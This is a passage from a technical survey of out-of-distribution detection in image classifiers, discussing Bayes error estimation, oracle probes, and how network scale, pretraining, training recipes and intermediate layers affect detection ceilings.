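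The nearest-neighbour bound also requires unlimited data, which is a worse problem. In the earlier example with one informative feature among 768, the ceiling is 0.998 and the Bayes error is 2.3%. But with 1,000 labelled examples of each kind, the nearest neighbour is far away, and by my estimate its label is wrong about a third of the time. The formula then puts the Bayes error above 21% and the ceiling below 0.91, which is far below the true ceiling. Anyone who trusted this bound would wrongly conclude that the encoder was at fault.

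Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi (2025), in *Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations*, tested the accuracy of such estimates on simulated pairs of classes with known Bayes errors. They compared nearest-neighbour estimators with two alternatives, one that estimates the density of each class and one that links all the points into a tree and counts the links between classes. Nearest neighbours were usually the most accurate, but keeping 95% of the estimation errors within a five-point range still took at least 1,000 examples per class, and 2,500 with only four features. In one scenario with 20 features and 1,000 examples per class, the supposed lower bound was up to 5.0 points above the true Bayes error. A classifier's penultimate layer usually has far more than 20 features, often hundreds or thousands.

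Compressing the features would bring neighbours closer together. *Evaluating Bayes Error Estimators on Real-World Datasets with FeeBee* (Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues, 2021) tested seven estimators on six image and text datasets and found that all needed some transformation of the raw data. But compression can raise the Bayes error, just as an encoder can lower a ceiling, so a lower bound on the error for the compressed features may not hold for the full ones.

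Renggli and colleagues also provide a way to check an estimator when nobody knows the true Bayes error. They replace a share $\rho$ of the labels with random ones, in both the training and test data. For two equally common classes, this raises the Bayes error by a known amount:

$$e_\rho = e + \rho\left(\tfrac12 - e\right)$$

If the Bayes error is 5%, randomising a fifth of the labels raises it to 14%, and a good estimator's result should rise by the same amount. A simpler check is to compare the estimated lower bound with a real classifier's error rate. In the example with 768 features, a good linear oracle has an error rate close to 2.3%, so a lower bound of 21% must be wrong.

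### Estimates from soft labels

Another approach uses soft labels instead of distances. A soft label is the probability $\eta_i$ that input $i$ is an outlier, and the average of $\min(\eta_i, 1-\eta_i)$ over the inputs estimates the Bayes error. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) study this estimator in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*. With 10,000 exact soft labels, the estimate is within 0.007 of the true Bayes error with 95% confidence, regardless of the number of features.

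Soft labels are hard to get. One source is the share of human annotators who choose each answer. With one annotator per image, every soft label is 0 or 1 and the estimated Bayes error is zero. More annotators reduce this bias, and Ushio and colleagues prove that about 50 per image keep it below 0.003 on a two-class version of CIFAR-10. The bias always lowers the estimate, so the limit on the ceiling is looser but still valid.

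However, annotators can introduce other errors. The people who supplied the CIFAR-10 soft labels saw images already shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, whereas the original labels were effectively assigned before the shrinking. The estimated Bayes error was higher than a vision transformer's error rate, which is impossible for a true Bayes error. Annotators also judge images rather than feature vectors, so their answers help estimate the ceiling for the inputs but don't measure what the encoder lost.

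For features, the natural source of soft labels is an oracle's predicted probabilities. If the oracle is calibrated, these match observed frequencies, so 30% of the inputs with a prediction of 0.3 are outliers. Ushio and colleagues show that calibration alone doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate of the Bayes error. With balanced data, an oracle that always predicts 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, but the estimator then returns a Bayes error of 50% for any features. More generally, a calibrated oracle gives the error rate of the best decision based on its output, which can't be lower than the Bayes error of the features.

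Isotonic calibration, which adjusts probabilities while preserving their order, provably leads to the right answer if the soft labels already rank the inputs correctly. But an oracle that ranks all inputs correctly has already reached the ceiling, and we don't know whether a given oracle has. For real networks, the practical evidence for a low ceiling is therefore indirect, namely that several different oracles level off at the same low score.

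### Reading oracle and detector scores together

That evidence is more convincing with a control showing that the same oracle succeeds when trained on the same examples with a different representation. In the materials benchmark, Yu and colleagues found near-chance probe scores even where the two groups differed substantially in standard measures of chemical composition. Training the probe on those measures would be a stricter control, because it would also reveal mismatched labels.

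In the table, "high" and "low" mean differences larger than the scores' uncertainty. Oracle scores come from a split by image unless the row lists a different split.

| Oracle scores | Best detector | Diagnosis the scores support |
|---|---|---|
| high | high | there is little left to gain on this pair of datasets |
| high, also on new outlier sets | low | the detector's formula misses a difference that carries over to other outliers |
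| high, but low on new outlier sets | low | the features contain a difference, but the oracle needed examples of these outliers to find it |
| high | near chance | a trained class may be among the outliers, so the labels need checking first |
| linear probe low, another oracle high | low | the difference is nonlinear, and the linear probe's error is not irreducible |
| all low and still rising with more data | low | there is too little data for a diagnosis |
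| all low and level, but high with another representation | low | the encoder has probably lost the difference |
| all low and level with every representation tried | low | the outliers may closely resemble ID inputs or belong to ID classes |
| all lower than the detector's score | higher | the oracles have failed, and the detector gives the better estimate of the ceiling |

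## Whether better representations raise the ceiling

Theory alone doesn't determine which of two separate encoders has the higher ceiling, because neither computes its features from the other's. Neither can exceed the ceiling for the images themselves, which is close to 1 when the outliers clearly show other objects. That leaves room to improve. Separate labels for dog breeds were enough to raise most detectors from chance to above 0.7. It is less clear how much of the possible improvement has come from larger networks, broader pretraining, newer training recipes and earlier layers.

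### Larger networks

In their scaling study, Li and colleagues compared twelve networks, ranging from a ResNet-18 to ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a very large transformer trained without labels on 142 million images. The range also included other networks trained on ImageNet-1k, with or without its labels, and several based on CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions. On ImageNet-OOD, the features became more separable along this series, but at "an extremely slow rate", and the linear oracle's shortfall was still over 5% for the largest network.

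Ordinary detectors improved too. With maximum softmax probability, FPR@95 on ImageNet-OOD fell from 83.2% for the ResNet-18 to 56.2% for ViT-G/14. Ordinary detectors still did worse than the oracle on every network.

The study doesn't show how much of the gain comes from size, because the networks also differ in architecture, training data, training objective and number of features. A ResNet-18 has 512 features and ViT-G/14 has 1,536, which gives a linear oracle more dimensions for separating in-distribution from out-of-distribution inputs.

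### Pretraining that covers the "unknown" classes

In a separate comparison of 54 networks, Li and colleagues plotted the AUROC of maximum softmax probability against accuracy on ImageNet-1k. The two rose together up to an accuracy of about 75%. Above that, AUROC on ImageNet-OOD varied much more, and some transformers and ConvNeXt networks had a higher AUROC than others with nearly the same accuracy. The networks with the higher AUROC had been pretrained to classify ImageNet-21K.

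ImageNet-OOD takes its outliers from ImageNet-21K. Its classes are not in ImageNet-1k, but these networks were already trained to distinguish them from the ImageNet-1k classes. That training may well raise the ceiling for this pair of datasets. This would be a real improvement, but it would provide little evidence about classes that appear in neither collection.

Rozumnyi and colleagues ran 21 detectors on eight networks and many outlier sets, and their results show how much this can matter. The table gives the lowest FPR@95 for three of the networks. EVA02-L was trained on ImageNet-21k labels before ImageNet-1k. DINOv3-7B is about 22 times larger and learned from 1.7 billion unlabeled images, and only its final linear layer was trained on ImageNet-1k labels.

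| Outlier set | Source of the outliers | ResNet-50 | EVA02-L | DINOv3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-21K | 64.1% | 18.8% | 38.4% |
| SSB-hard | ImageNet-21K | 73.1% | 33.1% | 51.4% |
| NINCO | elsewhere | 59.4% | 16.9% | 18.1% |
| OpenImage-O | elsewhere | 44.9% | 5.8% | 8.6% |
| Textures | elsewhere | 33.7% | 21.2% | 22.4% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | ImageNet-1k validation set | 80.2% | 65.0% | 64.4% |

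EVA02-L leads DINOv3-7B by 18 to 20 points on the two sets from ImageNet-21K. On the other sets it leads by less than 3 points or not at all, except on Species, where it leads by 8.8. The two networks also differ in more than their labels, so labels may not explain the whole gap. Still, anyone who judged encoders by ImageNet-OOD alone would overrate those trained on its classes.

### Outliers from inside ImageNet

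Fi-ImageNet-1k, in the last row of the table, is the hardest test for all eight networks. Rozumnyi and colleagues built it from mislabeled photographs in the ImageNet-1k validation set. One showed a tayra, a South American relative of the weasel, labeled "weasel", and another showed a Denison barb, a small fish, labeled "electric ray".

Two annotators judged each candidate independently, using a description from a language model, the results of a reverse image search, the original label, and lists of similar or easily confused ImageNet-1k classes. If they disagreed, a third joined them, and the image was kept only if all three agreed. An outlier also needed a specific name outside the 1,000 classes, and no ImageNet-1k object could be visible in the image. This left 655 images in 522 classes. Slightly over half show a close sibling of the class on the original label.

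The outliers went through the same collection process as the ID images, so detectors and oracles get less help from differences in style and resolution than on other benchmarks. The set is also unusually hard because every image had once passed a human check as a member of some ImageNet-1k class.

The best supervised result, an FPR@95 of 64.4%, comes from DINOv3-7B with a Mahalanobis variant. This is about 16 points lower than ResNet-50's, but DINOv3-7B has more than 250 times as many parameters. Its narrow lead over EVA02-L is well within sampling error, and EVA02-L has a higher AUROC (0.842 against 0.810). Pretraining on ImageNet-21K also helped modestly, lowering FPR@95 by an average of 4.7 points across seven pairs of networks with matching architectures.

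These are all detector scores rather than ceilings, because Rozumnyi and colleagues didn't train an oracle on labelled ID and outlier features. Training one well would be hard with this dataset. Half of it is about 330 images, far fewer than the 4,096 features of DINOv3-7B. There is also barely more than one image per class, so splitting the data by image would almost split it by class.

They did measure a different kind of oracle on vision-language models, which place images and text in one shared space. The score compares an image with the 1,000 ID class names and with a list of names for possible outliers. If $a(x,t)$ measures the similarity of image $x$ to name $t$, the familiarity score is

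$$s(x) = \frac{\sum_{\text{ID names}} a(x,t)}{\sum_{\text{ID names}} a(x,t) + \sum_{\text{outlier names}} a(x,t)}.$$

The oracle version uses the outliers' 522 true names. These names are fixed, so the score depends only on the image's features and shows what detection performance those features allow.

| FPR@95 on Fi-ImageNet-1k | CLIP-B/16 | SigLIP2-g |
|---|---|---|
| best detector without outlier names | 87.0% | 71.8% |
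| with lookalike names from a language model | 73.4% | 51.3% |
| with the true outlier names | 33.6% | 6.0% |

Switching to SigLIP2-g, the newer and larger model, improved the ordinary detector by 15 points and the oracle by 28, so the better representation contained much more information than the detector could use. Rozumnyi and colleagues conclude that current vision-language features are sufficient and that the list of names is the bottleneck.

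The 6.0% somewhat overstates performance, because the names describe the test images and new outliers would include classes missing from the list. Even so, a list of names probably could not work this well if tayras and weasels had the same features. For the supervised networks, nobody has shown whether the 64.4% comes from the features or from the detectors.

### One architecture, 56 training recipes

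More accurate classifiers don't always make better detectors, even when the architecture is fixed. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet-1k but with different recipes. Average AUROC over eight outlier sets rose with accuracy up to the level of the original recipe, about 76%, and then declined slightly. The most accurate network, at 80.9%, had one of the lowest averages, 0.743, while a network trained in a standard way, with 75.9% accuracy, averaged 0.889.

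The recipes behind the decline include MixUp, which blends pairs of images and their labels, and CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another. The most accurate network uses the "TorchVision 2" recipe, which combines both with further regularisation. The next table gives FPR@95 on iNaturalist for two detectors.

| Training recipe | Largest logit | ReAct |
|---|---|---|
| original | 30.6% | 16.8% |
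| MixUp | 57.7% | 40.5% |
| CutMix | 70.9% | 58.5% |
| TorchVision 2 | 77.5% | 88.6% |

Krumpl and colleagues found that these recipes compress the features. The vectors become shorter and less varied, and under TorchVision 2 the share of entries near zero grows more than a hundredfold. Compression does not necessarily lose information. For example, dividing every feature by ten is reversible, so it leaves the ceiling unchanged, but it would ruin a detector that clips features at a fixed value. ReAct, which clips unusually large values, lost the most performance.

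Their analysis of variance also supports this. A lower ceiling should tend to hurt all detectors that use the features, which would appear as an effect of the network alone. That effect explains 9.7% of the variation in AUROC, while the interaction between network and detector explains 21.1%. Distance-based detectors such as nearest neighbours also declined less than ReAct. Much of the decline therefore seems to come from detectors designed around the original recipe, although only an oracle for each network could settle this.

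Detection can also improve without any change in the representation. *Variational Filtering for Bayesian Last Layers with an Independent Binary Probit Surrogate* (Marković, Heins and colleagues, 2026) kept a DINOv3 encoder frozen, which left the features' ceiling unchanged, and varied only how the last layer learned from CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. On three pairs of datasets, FPR@95 fell by a factor of 1.4 to 3.2 compared with the better of two standard methods.

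### Earlier layers and combinations of layers

The full output of an earlier layer has a ceiling at least as high as the last layer's, but researchers usually reduce each layer to one summary vector. In a transformer, the final summary vector also draws on vectors for separate patches of the image, which the earlier summary leaves out. An earlier summary vector can therefore have a lower ceiling than the last one. Concatenating the two guarantees a ceiling at least as high as the last vector's.

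*Mysteries of the Deep* (Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2025) tested individual layers of several kinds of encoder and found that most had their best AUROC at the final layer. This doesn't show that earlier layers have lower ceilings, because the paper scored each of them with the output stage that the network had learned for its final layer.

Combining layers worked better, but the gains varied by model. Averaging the scores of three to six layers gave the largest gains. CLIP models benefited most, while detection with supervised transformers hardly changed. With some larger models, adding more layers made detection worse.

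Combining two layers' scores can lower the AUROC even when it raises the ceiling. Suppose the last layer's score separates outliers from ID inputs by 2 standard deviations, which gives an AUROC of 0.921, and an earlier layer's score separates them by only 0.5, with independent Gaussian noise. The best weighting of the two gives a separation of $\sqrt{2^2+0.5^2} \approx 2.06$ and an AUROC of 0.928. A plain average gives a separation of $(2+0.5)/\sqrt2 \approx 1.77$ and an AUROC of 0.894, which is worse than the last layer alone. The average helps only if the earlier layer's separation is more than about 41% of the last layer's.

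Good weights depend on the outliers. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses an oracle to pick the best layer for each outlier set and finds that the choice changes with the kind of shift. Meza De la Jara and colleagues choose layers without using outliers, by searching for combinations that produce tightly concentrated scores on ID images. With CLIP ViT-B/16, this cut FPR@95 from 57.3% to 25.5% on Textures but raised it from 37.4% to 45.6% on SUN, a scene dataset.

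Early layers help most with changes in appearance. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026) re-encodes the activations of several layers as long vectors in which most entries are zero. The method compares an image's vector at each layer with the average vector for its predicted class, then averages the similarities across layers. On a ViT-B/16, Textures and the distorted photographs of ImageNet-C were easiest to detect at earlier layers, while NINCO and ImageNet-R were easiest to detect at the last layer.

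The gains followed the same pattern. On Textures, the method's AUROC was 0.953, against 0.925 for the best of seven other detectors. It led by 0.001 on NINCO and tied on SSB-hard.

Karmacharya and colleagues interpret the advantage of earlier layers as evidence that final-layer methods discard useful structure. In ResNet-50, at least, the penultimate features still contain most of that structure. On this network, the multi-layer method scored 0.976 on Textures and 0.643 on SSB-hard, below the last layer's oracle scores of 0.993 and 0.968. Earlier layers can in principle take a detector past the last layer's ceiling, but on these datasets, in practice they help by making some differences easier to find without outlier examples.

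Trained probes give a more direct comparison of what the layers contain. In *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025), classifiers on intermediate layers were generally more accurate than those on the last layer across six datasets with shifted images. But the classifiers had to name the object despite the shift, so the result doesn't measure how well those layers separate outliers from ID inputs.

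### The price of richer features

Adding features can lower a detector's score even though it can't lower the ceiling. In the earlier example, with a shift of four standard deviations along one of 768 features, the ceiling was 0.998 and the Mahalanobis detector scored 0.61. Adding another 768 features, one of which shifts by two standard deviations, raises the ceiling to 0.999 but lowers the detector's score to 0.60, because the new signal is too small to make up for the noise in the other 767 new features. To keep the score at 0.61, the new features would have to increase the squared shift by about 41%.

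Real detectors show similar losses, and a stronger encoder helps little if the detector's formula doesn't suit it. When Karmacharya and colleagues added intermediate layers, relative Mahalanobis sometimes got worse, while nearest neighbours improved. On Fi-ImageNet-1k, Rozumnyi and colleagues report an FPR@95 of 93.0% for the plain Mahalanobis detector on DINOv3-7B, slightly worse than its 91.0% on ResNet-50. Rescaling the vectors to unit length lowered DINOv3-7B's rate to 74.8%, and the relative version of the detector lowered it to 64.4%. Varying vector lengths therefore caused a large part of the problem, so the number of directions can't be the whole explanation.

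Out-of-distribution detection also conflicts with tolerance of harmless changes. Li and colleagues point out that designers build networks, and choose ways of varying the training images, to keep predictions the same when an object moves or the picture gets noisier. Using those predictions to detect such changes works against that goal. When they trained a CIFAR-10 network to be uncertain about example outliers, its accuracy on shifted images of familiar classes dropped by more than 10%.

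The conflict is milder for features than for predictions. An encoder can represent blur even if the last layer doesn't use that information, so a high ceiling doesn't require a fragile classifier. But the detector's designer still has to decide whether it should flag blurred images. Karmacharya and colleagues count better detection of ImageNet-C as a success, but a detector meant only for new classes should accept those images.

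A detailed representation can cause detection errors even when the data haven't shifted. Li and colleagues imagine ID data with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common, each dog breed is a hundred times rarer than each cat breed, so a detector that flags rare breeds will rate every dog as more anomalous than any cat. A representation that recorded only "dog" or "cat" would avoid this error, but a detector using it couldn't identify an unfamiliar breed.
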